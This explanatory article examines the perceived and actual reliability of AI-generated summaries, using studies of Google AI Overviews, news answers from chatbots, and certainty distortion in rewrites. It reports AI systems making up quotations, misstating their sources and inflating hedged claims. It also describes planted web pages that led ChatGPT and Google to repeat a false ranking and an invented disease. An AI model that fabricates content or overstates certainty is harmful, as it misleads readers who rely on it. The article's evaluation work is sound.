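# How reliable AI-generated summaries seem to readers, and how reliable they are

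## What perceived and actual reliability mean, and how to compare them

In an AI-generated summary, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of writing to continue a text) restates the content of one or more sources. Such summaries appear in chatbots, office software and search engines, including Google, which puts one (the AI Overview) above its ordinary results. Readers usually have little besides the summary itself to help them decide how much to trust it. Perceived reliability is how likely a reader thinks a summary is to be correct. Actual reliability covers two easily confused properties: accuracy, which is whether the content is true, and faithfulness, which is whether it matches the source, with the same scope and certainty, even where the source is wrong.

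In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had one of Google's Gemini models paraphrase a sentence from research on parents. According to the original, if a birth is a positive life event, the happiness response to a child "may be strongest when the event is first experienced". In the paraphrase, the happiness "is strongest during the first experience". The paraphrase is fluent and a little easier to read. But the model changed "may be" to "is" and dropped the opening "if", turning the condition that a birth is a happy event into an assumption.

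Is the paraphrase true? Does it match its source? Does the reader believe it?

It does not match. The "may" marked the sentence as a hypothesis, and nothing in the sentence the model received supported an "is". The sentence appears to come from *Happiness*, a study by the demographers Myrskylä and Margolis (2012), whose working paper has it in almost the same words. There, it is one of two rival guesses set out before the data. The other was that parents who already have a child feel surer of their skills and cope better, which would make later births the happier ones.

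Yet the paraphrase is more or less true. Myrskylä and Margolis later found, in British and German households, that the first two children raised their parents' happiness and the third did not. *Children's Sex and the Happiness of Parents*, which builds on those results, puts the gain at a second birth at about half the gain at the first. The gains were also temporary, which a reader would hardly guess from the paraphrase. Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts sounded more confident, but did not ask whether they believed this paraphrase.

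### Faithful but false, true but unfaithful

The opposite case, a summary that is faithful to its source but false, occurred in early 2026. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes posting an invented article on his personal website. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, cited a contest in South Dakota and put Germain first. He recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked. Comparing those answers with the web page would not have revealed the error, because the page itself was false.

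A similar-looking experiment separates truth from faithfulness less cleanly. Researchers put out material about bixonimania, an invented condition supposedly caused by staring at screens, and several popular chatbots then presented it as real, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. But Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* calls the falsehood "painfully obvious", and the planted papers stated that they were made up. A faithful summary would have said so. The chatbots' answers were therefore unfaithful as well as false, and their errors can't be blamed on the bad source.

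In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argue that a summary may include true information absent from its source if doing so makes the summary better, though they acknowledge that researchers disagree on this. A sports report, for instance, is better when its writer knows the game. They call such additions factual hallucinations. In one example, a model's summary of a news article about the London mayoral election correctly added "2016", though the article never mentioned the year.

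Their own results raise a practical objection to their view. More than 90% of the details that models of that time added from outside the article were wrong. The summary that got the year right also mentioned a Conservative MP who does not exist. Newer models may well add better details. But for a reader who wants to know what an article contains, a true addition is as misleading as a false one, and the reader cannot tell the two apart without opening the article. Scoring accuracy and faithfulness separately avoids having to settle the dispute.

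### Where the text of a summary comes from

A model can write using only what it learned in training, without a document in its input. Alternatively, the system running the model can search for pages, copy text from them into the model's input, and have the model write an answer from that text, usually with citations. Summarizing an uploaded file works the same way, but without the search.

An answer from memory has no particular source, so a reader can check whether it is true but not whether it is faithful to a source. A reader can check a cited answer for both, though the citation shows only that the system attached a page to the sentence, and the page may not support it. Germain adds that some tools search the web only for details they lack, and that users cannot always tell when a tool has searched.

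### Hedges, caveats and expressed certainty

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "may", "suggests" or "possibly". A caveat states a limit of the evidence, such as that the sample was small, the animals were mice, or the parents lived in only two countries. Dropping a caveat often leads to overgeneralization, which means applying a finding to a wider population or set of conditions than the study covered. For example, a summary might state that "first children bring the most happiness" without mentioning that the parents lived in Britain or Germany.

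Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim, regardless of the evidence for it. Belem and colleagues contrast a sentence in which "there is evidence to suggest that X may cause Y" with one in which the researchers "conclude that X causes Y". The proposed link is the same in both. When rewriting changes the expressed certainty, they call the change certainty distortion, which can be inflation (a rise) or deflation (a fall). They rightly treat expressed certainty as separate from truth. A true claim can be worded tentatively, as in "The Earth may orbit the Sun", and it is just as easy to state a false claim confidently.

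### Putting a number on a reader's confidence

Belief and accuracy have to be on the same scale to be compared. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. A probability and a share of correct answers are both between 0 and 1, so it makes sense to subtract one from the other. The paper's calibration gap is instead the difference between people's confidence and the model's own confidence.

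Suppose a reader judges N summaries, of which K are accurate, and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. Overestimation is the average confidence minus the share of summaries that are accurate:

Overestimation = (sum of confidences ÷ N) − (K ÷ N)

A negative result means that the reader trusts the summaries too little. Being right on average is a weak requirement, however, because excess trust in one summary can cancel excess doubt about another. Calibration asks for more: agreement between confidence and frequency at each level of confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, give the example of someone who reports 75% confidence over a series of answers and is well calibrated if 75% of them are correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It requires sorting the summaries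 into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), taking the difference between average confidence and share accurate within each bin, dropping the sign, and averaging over the bins with each one weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (number in bin ÷ N) × |average confidence in bin − share accurate in bin|

Discrimination is the ability to give correct items higher confidence than incorrect ones. Its measure is the AUC (for "area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen accurate summary gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen inaccurate one. To find it, pair every accurate summary with every inaccurate one, which makes K × (N − K) pairs, and count the wins, where the accurate summary has the higher confidence, and the ties:

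AUC = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ (K × (N − K))

An AUC of 1 is perfect, and guessing would give 0.5. The formula Steyvers and colleagues print has no term for ties. Applied literally, it would give a reader who always answers "80%" an AUC of 0, as if they had got every pair backwards. By convention, each tie usually counts as half a point, which gives this reader an AUC of 0.5.

Here is an invented example. Three readers judge the same ten summaries, six of which are accurate.

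| Reader | Confidence in the six accurate summaries | Confidence in the four inaccurate summaries | Overestimation | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% | 15% | 0 | 0.12 | 1 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Reader A's confidences all fall in one bin, where the average confidence is 0.80 and 60% of the summaries are accurate, a difference of 0.20. Reader B's fall in two bins. In the upper bin, the average confidence is 0.90 and every summary is accurate, a difference of 0.10. In the lower bin, the average confidence is 0.15 and no summary is accurate, a difference of 0.15. The weighted average of B's differences is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. B's overestimation is zero, because B's average confidence across all the summaries is 60%, the same as the share that are accurate. The AUC compares each of the 6 accurate summaries with each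 of the 4 inaccurate ones, which gives 24 pairs. B is more confident in the accurate summary in every pair, so B's AUC is 24 ÷ 24 = 1. A and C are equally confident in both summaries in every pair, and each tie counts as half, so their AUC is 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5.

C has the lowest calibration error of the three readers but cannot tell a good summary from a bad one. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), which deals with models' confidence in their own answers, makes the general point that discrimination can be high while calibration is poor, or the reverse. It calls confidence with no discrimination "entirely uninformative", which goes slightly too far. C's 60% gives no information about which summaries to trust, but it is a correct warning about the batch as a whole.

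The warning matters when readers have to decide whether to use a summary. If they accept any summary they think is more likely right than wrong, A and C accept all ten, including the four false ones, and B accepts only the six good ones. If the stakes are higher and a summary needs 75% confidence before anyone uses it unchecked, A and B make the same choices as before, but C accepts none and checks all ten. At this threshold, C's calibration keeps C from using the four false summaries unchecked, which A still does. C has to do this checking because C lacks B's discrimination between good and false summaries.

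Something close to Reader B's cancellation occurs in real data, though for a model's confidence in its own decisions and with far worse discrimination. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) covers 554 placement decisions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, of which 296 were correct. The model's raw confidence averaged 97%, about 44 points too high. Mathematical rescaling reduced the average excess to practically zero, but the calibration error was still 0.157. The AUC barely changed, from 0.644 to 0.623, so the model's confidence was still about as poor a guide to which decisions were right.

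ECE also has weaknesses. It ignores direction, as Steyvers and colleagues point out, so a given value may come from too much trust, too little, or a mixture. It also depends on the choice of bins. Reader B's ECE of 0.12 disappears if all of B's judgments go into a single wide bin. Finally, ECE needs many judgments. Each participant in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues rated 40 answers, which left too few per bin, so they computed AUC for each person but ECE only for whole groups, and a group's ECE may not describe anyone in it.

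Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. It is a behavior, and neither ECE nor AUC measures it directly. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) similarly notes that checking whether a model's confidence is calibrated is often not enough to understand the risk, because it leaves out what people do with the answer. A low rate of overreliance doesn't prove good judgment, since a reader who rejects everything never overrelies. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) therefore separates cases where people followed a model's good advice on law-school admission questions from cases where they followed its bad advice, and compares their confidence in the two.

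### What a credibility rating can and cannot show

In many studies, readers rate how believable or trustworthy a text is, often from 1 to 7, rather than estimating the probability that it is correct. These ratings measure perceived credibility. Subtracting an accuracy rate from them is meaningless, because no point on the scale stands for "correct 70% of the time". Converting the ratings to percentages doesn't solve this, because the choice of conversion can determine whether readers seem to overestimate or underestimate accuracy. For example, if summaries with an average rating of 5 are accurate 70% of the time, dividing 5 by 7 puts readers' trust at 71%, a slight overestimate. Treating 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%, which is just as reasonable, puts it at 67%, an underestimate.

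The steps on a rating scale are also not necessarily equal. Going from 6 to 7 may take much more conviction than going from 4 to 5. Researchers often assume equal steps anyway, sometimes with good reason. Myrskylä and Margolis stretched a four-step British happiness question to match a German scale from 0 to 10, and treated happiness scores as ordinary numbers partly because earlier work had found that doing so made little difference. That finding supports comparing ratings with other ratings, but not with a share of correct answers.

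Ratings still put summaries in order, which is enough for some purposes. The AUC depends only on that order, so a researcher can compute it from one reader's 1-to-7 ratings as well as from percentages, and learn whether that reader finds accurate summaries more credible than inaccurate ones. Ratings also suit experiments that randomly assign readers to see a summary with or without its hedges. If the average rating is higher without the hedges, removing them made the summary more credible. The researcher can't tell from the ratings whether readers now overestimate the probability that the summary is accurate, but if the hedges were warranted, trust has moved in the wrong direction.

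## How often AI summaries misstate their sources

Google has reported that more than two billion people see its AI Overviews. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked several thousand of these summaries against the pages they cite. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 searches for queries that were trending in the United States, each from a fresh browser with no search history. An AI Overview appeared in 7,583 of these searches (13.7%). The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for other queries.

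The researchers downloaded the cited pages and used a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to check the overviews against them. The model first split each overview into claims of one fact each. An overview about the 2026 NFL Draft became 13 claims, with a separate one for almost every television channel showing the event. The model left out ESPN, and such omissions were its usual fault at this step. In 100 overviews that two people checked by hand, it missed 273 facts but got 24 of 1,379 claims wrong.

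The model then compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited, and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The pages directly support the claim | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader or less specific terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict with each other | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | 2,609 | 2.7% |
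| Omitted | The retrieved text does not address the claim | 6,840 | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. Sources contradicted or disagreed about 4.1% of all claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. When two people relabelled 100 of the claims, they agreed with the model on 98.

Even so, the 89% support rate is an incomplete measure of faithfulness. The model that split the overviews into claims was instructed to skip advice and speculation, such as "The company may benefit in the future," so many hedged sentences were never checked. Comparing an overview's claims with its sources also cannot reveal caveats that the overview dropped. The "vague" label is lenient too. One claim with that label gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars that the cited page had given for the 2025 ceremony.

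### From claims to whole overviews

The 98,020 claims came from 7,491 overviews. (The other 92 contained no checkable claims or cited only social media, which the researchers did not download.) That makes about 13 claims per overview, of which about 1.4 were unsupported:

98,020 ÷ 7,491 ≈ 13.1

10,816 ÷ 7,491 ≈ 1.4

This average of 1.4 unsupported claims per overview does not show how many overviews contain one. The average would be the same if about 11% of overviews had 13 unsupported claims each and the rest had none, or if the claims were spread as evenly as possible, with one or two in every overview.

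Xu and colleagues found that the sources supported every claim in 3,141 overviews (41.9%), so 58.1% had at least one unsupported claim. If each overview had 13 claims, each with an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, only about 22% of overviews would have no unsupported claims (0.89^13). The actual share is higher, so unsupported claims are concentrated in certain overviews, partly because overviews vary in length. In 205 overviews, the sources supported fewer than half of the claims, and in 64 they supported none.

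### Why "unsupported" does not mean "false"

One overview listed AXS as a place to buy tickets for the Coachella festival. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, so the claim counts as unsupported, but AXS may well have sold tickets. Google's weather figures may also have been right when it showed them, but it takes temperatures and forecasts from live data, and the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded them. This is the main reason the sources supported only 48.2% of claims in the climate category.

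The missing social media pages matter more. Of the 9,449 claims labelled "incorrect" or "omitted", 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all 5,658, Xu and colleagues calculate, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That figure is too low even as a best case, because more than 1,400 of these claims contradicted a page that the researchers did read. A second, supporting page would only make them "ambiguous", which still counts as unsupported. Counting only the "omitted" claims among the 5,658 as supported gives a minimum of about 6.7%.

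A claim can be supported by its source and still be false, as Germain's invented hot-dog ranking showed. Xu and colleagues rated websites on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, and those cited in overviews averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for the ordinary first-page results. But they found that source quality and claim support were largely independent, so Google could cite better websites and still misstate them.

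### An accuracy test and Google's reply

The AI start-up Oumi tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times, using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of over 4,000 short factual questions with known answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of overviews had the right answer in the first round, when Google was using its Gemini 2 model. After the switch to Gemini 3, in early 2026, 91% did. These figures cover only the answer to each question, not any other facts in the overview.

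Some of the wrong answers misstated good sources. When asked about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google found the website that lists Ma as a member, but its overview stated that there was no record of his membership. Other errors began with the sources. One overview gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum after drawing on conflicting pages.

As accuracy rose, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. Only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported.

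Google called the test seriously flawed. In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a spokesperson objects that the test used one AI to grade another, that SimpleQA is old and full of errors, and that its questions are unlike real searches. The last objection is a good one, because OpenAI kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Overviews probably do better than 91% on everyday factual questions. But the choice of questions can't explain why support fell, because Oumi compared the two models on the same ones.

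The errors in SimpleQA probably matter less. Google prefers a corrected version with about a quarter of the questions, but Oumi points out that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. The objection to AI grading is harder to dismiss. Oumi checked its graders by hand on only small samples, one of them just 25 overviews, and it sells a platform for building such models. It is also easier to judge whether an answer matches a known date or name than whether a web page supports every sentence, so the 91% figure is more reliable than the 56% figure.

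### Medical questions

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) measured source quality, support and accuracy separately. In September 2026 they asked Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

The researchers scored source quality on six criteria, such as whether a page has a qualified author and whether it discloses its funding. The pages that overviews cited scored slightly lower than the top five ordinary results on four criteria, and about the same on the other two. Xu and colleagues had found that the cited sources were better than the ordinary results, but they rated whole websites, across all topics.

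The cited pages often did not support the overviews' statements. The researchers could check 12,175 of the 24,060 statements against the pages cited for them, and Oumi's claim-checking model, HallOumi, classified 47.1% of those as supported. Human checkers differed from HallOumi on 19 of a sample of 100 statements, and in 16 of those cases they saw support where HallOumi had found none. Correcting for these disagreements raises the estimate to 56.7%, with a wide margin of error (45.3% to 68.6%). Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One overview included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

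OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the physicians' lists. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and warning signs. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points and errors in the included content for 11%, so the 54.2% is not the share of statements that were true. Where a list had a general requirement to contain no incorrect information, 93.4% of overviews met it.

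That reassuring figure leaves out some serious errors. For 2,065 questions, physicians had identified specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one of them. One claim the physicians listed was that blood levels should be checked every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. But when a question described an emergency, the overview advised seeking care with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time.

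Accuracy was unrelated to support, with a correlation of 0.01 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Overviews with no citations scored about as well on accuracy and completeness combined (40.4%) as those with citations (39.2%). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may answer largely from its training, or write the answer before looking for matching citations.

Another explanation is that the support rate concerns statements in the overview, while the accuracy score depends mostly on what the overview leaves out. HallOumi's mistakes would weaken any correlation further. So although the result shows that readers can't assume well-cited health answers are more accurate than others, it doesn't show that checking a citation is pointless.

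### Why the support rates differ so much

The three audits of AI Overviews put the share of supported claims anywhere from about half to nearly nine-tenths.

| Audit | Questions | Text compared with each claim | Checking model | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, about half on sports | Every page the overview cited | Grok 4.1 | 89% |
| Oumi | Hard factual questions | The passages that the links pointed to | HallOumi++ | 67% |
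| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, averaging 44 words | The pages cited for that statement | HallOumi | 47%, or 57% after correction |

Xu and colleagues used the most lenient test, counting a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it. The typical overview in their sample cited eight pages. In Oumi's test, a claim could fail even if the evidence was on the right page, a few paragraphs below the linked passage. Agnoli and colleagues came closest to what a reader does when clicking the citation beside a sentence, but their questions were much longer than most searches. The studies differed in their questions, texts and checking models, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the difference in results. Topic alone doesn't explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues found 94.8% support for health claims, though from only 74 health overviews.

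### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, counted whole answers instead of individual claims. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them, and at least a minor issue in 81%.

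The most common issue was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included missing citations and citations that did not support the text. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%, and a lack of context 14%. Gemini raised the total considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. The figure for the other three chatbots together works out at about 34%.

Many of the accuracy errors were out-of-date facts. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Others were misreadings. Gemini described US tariffs on Canada and Mexico as covering "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited presented them as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. Perplexity made up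 two quotations about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham and altered a third.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one. Some of this improvement may come from the questions, which the organizers had to choose further in advance the second time. That left fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which chatbots handle badly.

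The journalists did not rate any human-written answers for comparison, and they worked for broadcasters that want more control over how AI companies use their reporting. The models are also old, as ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o. Even so, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still repeating these figures in July 2026.

### AI against ten headache specialists

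An error rate is hard to judge without knowing how well people do at the same task. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with human experts. Ten headache specialists, with an average of 21.9 years of medical experience, each wrote a summary of 200 to 300 words on one clinical question. Anthropic's Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 answered the same ten questions, using a system that searched the medical database PubMed, picked out relevant abstracts, condensed each one and combined the results.

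Each specialist then rated all four summaries for each of five questions they had not answered themselves, without knowing who or what had written each summary. For the first three ratings below, a summary started with 10 points and lost one for each flaw. Usefulness was an overall score from 1 to 10.

| Author | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
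| Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

Sonnet scored almost the same as the specialists on correctness. None of the differences between them was statistically significant, though the gap in usefulness was close (p = 0.057), and with 50 ratings per author the study could easily have missed a modest difference. GPT-4o scored significantly lower than the specialists on every measure. Reviewers ranked the specialist's summary first in 26 of 50 cases and correctly identified it in 32, compared with about 12 or 13 expected from guessing.

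This is strong evidence that AI can summarize research well under good conditions. Here, a headache specialist had helped tune the system on three other questions, and the system searched a medical database, not the open web. The summaries date from early 2025, so newer models may do even better. But ten questions in one specialty are too few to give an error rate for medical summaries in general.

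The specialists and Sonnet also lost points for different faults, although their correctness scores were nearly equal. The specialists lost an average of 0.18 points for misinterpreting the literature. Sonnet lost 0.30 for fabricated content and nothing for fabricated citations. If the deductions add up to Sonnet's total loss of 0.88, it lost about 0.58 for misinterpretation, about three times as much as the specialists. The specialists would then have lost most of their points for content or citations that reviewers took to be fabricated, perhaps because they sometimes gave opinions without a reference.

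In their comments, reviewers noted other differences. One human-written summary recommended "inhalation of 100%", leaving out the word "oxygen". Some AI summaries described themselves as systematic reviews, a mistake that reviewers thought no human author would make. One reviewer correctly identified the specialist's summary but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it included the doses.

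## How rewriting changes the certainty of a claim

A radiologist saw extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and listed the lung disease COPD as one of several possible explanations. When the language model Qwen3 8B paraphrased the sentence, it dropped the hedge and attributed the space to COPD. The finding is still correct and the radiologist had mentioned COPD, so a check for invented details could easily miss the error. But a doctor who relied on the paraphrase might decide too early to treat COPD.

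Belem and colleagues open their study of certainty distortion with this case, and then measure how often such changes happen.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Suppose every text has an expressed certainty between 0 and 1. For a single rewrite, the change is:

Change = certainty of the rewrite − certainty of the source

The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which the change is not zero, whether positive (inflation) or negative (deflation):

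Certainty distortion = rewrites with a change ÷ all rewrites

The rate counts changes in both directions, so a rewrite that raises a claim's certainty can't cancel one that lowers it. But the rate doesn't measure the size of the change, so a barely noticeable shift counts as much as a change from "may" to "is".

Nobody can tell from reading a sentence that its certainty is 0.6. The researchers first tried classifiers trained to score one text at a time, but these scored moderately confident sentences so high that the scores had little room to rise. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 when the findings "strongly support" it.

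The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini compare the two texts side by side. The model saw them as Text A and Text B, without being told which was the original, and chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, because models often favor a text for its position. If both judgments favored the same text but differed in strength, the researchers kept the weaker judgment. If they favored opposite texts, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

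An earlier version of this judge, which had three possible answers, detected 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. But it also rated one text as more certain in 13 of 100 pairs written to be equally certain. Some of the measured distortion is therefore probably noise, and a rate of 12% or 13% may mean very little.

The researchers also checked the final judge, GPT-5.4-mini, against people. They had 129 adults with university degrees compare scientific findings with models' rewrites, 20 pairs each. They then measured how closely each annotator's answers followed the average of everyone else's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average annotator scored 0.34 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.47, so the model predicted the typical reader's impression better than a typical reader did.

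That is a low bar, because the annotators barely agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A measured change in certainty is therefore an average impression that many individual readers would not share. The annotators also saw only scientific findings, and some of the judge's ratings in radiology were odd. For example, two sentences both left open whether there was fluid around the heart, but the judge rated the one that called this "difficult to determine" as clearly more certain than the one that called such fluid "difficult to exclude".

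### How often certainty changes, and in which direction

Five models rewrote 397 sentences from research papers and 800 from radiology reports, half of them chosen for their hedged wording. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote each scientific finding as a New York Times journalist might, and simplified each radiology sentence for a patient. The first four columns of figures show the share of rewrites that changed the certainty. The last two show how many rewrites inflated the certainty for each one that deflated it.

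| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Ratio, science | Ratio, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
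| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Average distortion across the four tasks ranged from 30% for GPT-5.4-nano to 49% for Llama. Rewriting findings as news changed their certainty the most. In one finding, studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. GPT-5.4-nano kept those words, but Claude, Gemini and Qwen all wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" this.

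Inflation was typically 1.5 to 2 times as common as deflation. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano and Llama on science, where the two were about equally common, and Llama on radiology, where deflation was more common. Models could also change the same claim in opposite directions. One source sentence included the phrase "the remarkable efficacy" to describe a method of delivering drugs to ovarian tumors. In Claude's news version the method "shows promise", while in Llama's it is a "breakthrough".

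Heavily hedged sentences have more room to gain certainty than to lose it, but this does not seem to fully explain why models inflate certainty more often than they deflate it. The researchers ranked the sources by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. On science, every model except GPT-5.4-nano inflated between 50% and 75% of the least certain sentences, but deflated only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also inflated about a fifth of the sentences that were already confident. Gemini, for instance, changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

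Cutting words explains only part of the inflation. Hedges take up space, and shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate a claim's certainty. But several models still did so in about half of their news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

The judge noticed some difference in certainty in 75% of the news rewrites, but most of the changes were slight. If only "clearly" more or less certain rewrites count, the share falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%, depending on the model. This is a strict test, since the judge had to answer "clearly" in both orders. Even under this test, four of the five models made claims clearly more certain 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they made them clearly less certain.

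### Journalists and larger models

Journalists change the certainty of findings too. Each finding in the dataset comes with a sentence from a published news story, and the judge detected a change in 23.9% of these sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites. Belem and colleagues present this as a rough check on the size of the effect, not a controlled comparison. The journalists were writing whole stories, perhaps with other information, and nobody had asked them to restate one sentence.

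The selection of examples also favors the journalists. The researchers kept only findings whose news sentence human raters had scored highly for matching the finding's content. This would tend to remove the news sentences that strayed furthest from the findings, and the models' rewrites were not filtered this way. A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentences and the same instructions.

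Distortion remained common in larger models. In the news task, it fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% to 69.5% between the two Gemini models tested. GPT-5.4 was slightly worse than GPT-5.4-nano, at 46.1% against 44.3%.

The direction of the changes in certainty differed more than their total. GPT-5.4 inflated the certainty of only 15.1% of its science news rewrites, which leaves 31.0% that it deflated, about twice as many. This is the opposite of the "general bias toward inflating expressed certainty" that Belem and colleagues conclude exists. On radiology, the model fits the general pattern, with 16.2% of paraphrases inflated and under 3% deflated. Whether an AI rewrite sounds too sure therefore depends on the model and the kind of text.

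Rewriting can change the opinions a text expresses as well as its findings. *Stance Drift* (2026) tested how well nine models, most of them older, preserved a writer's stance on a proposition, which could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement. None scored above 0.7, where 1 is perfect and random choice would score 0.2.

### Longer texts and repeated rewriting

Belem and colleagues had the same five models paraphrase 500 whole research abstracts and also summarize each in a single sentence. The judge matched the claims in the new text to those in the abstract, then compared their certainty. The models changed the certainty of 15.0% to 24.8% of matched claims, and made claims more certain between 3.1 and 11.3 times as often as less certain. For whole sections of radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of matched claims.

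These percentages are lower than those for single sentences, but they are percentages of claims, not of whole texts. The comparison also covers only claims that appear in both texts, so it leaves out any caveat that a model dropped entirely.

The evidence for these lopsided ratios, which would be alarming if accurate, is weaker than the evidence for the single-sentence results. No independent annotators checked the judge on whole documents. For radiology, the researchers built 160 pairs with known differences in certainty, but they used those pairs to improve the judge's instructions, so the pairs can't also be used to test it. They had no such pairs for abstracts.

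People also paste one model's output into another, or ask for another draft. To simulate this, the researchers had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, and compared each with the original. Nearly all the distortion of scientific findings came in the first paraphrase, but inflation of radiology sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while deflation stayed roughly flat.

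The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging words as the scientific ones, so the models had more hedges to weaken or remove. In one chain of rewrites, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Each change is small enough to pass as a paraphrase of the previous version. Readers of the last version usually don't have the original, so they can't see how far the claim has moved.

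### Asking a model to keep the certainty

To reduce distortion, Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the science prompts, one at a time: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites.

The instruction about certainty mainly changed the direction of the distortion. The full set of instructions cut the share of paraphrases that overstated a claim's certainty from 26.7% to 19.4%, but the share that understated it fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%. The two errors were then about equally common, and around 40% of paraphrases still contained one or the other.

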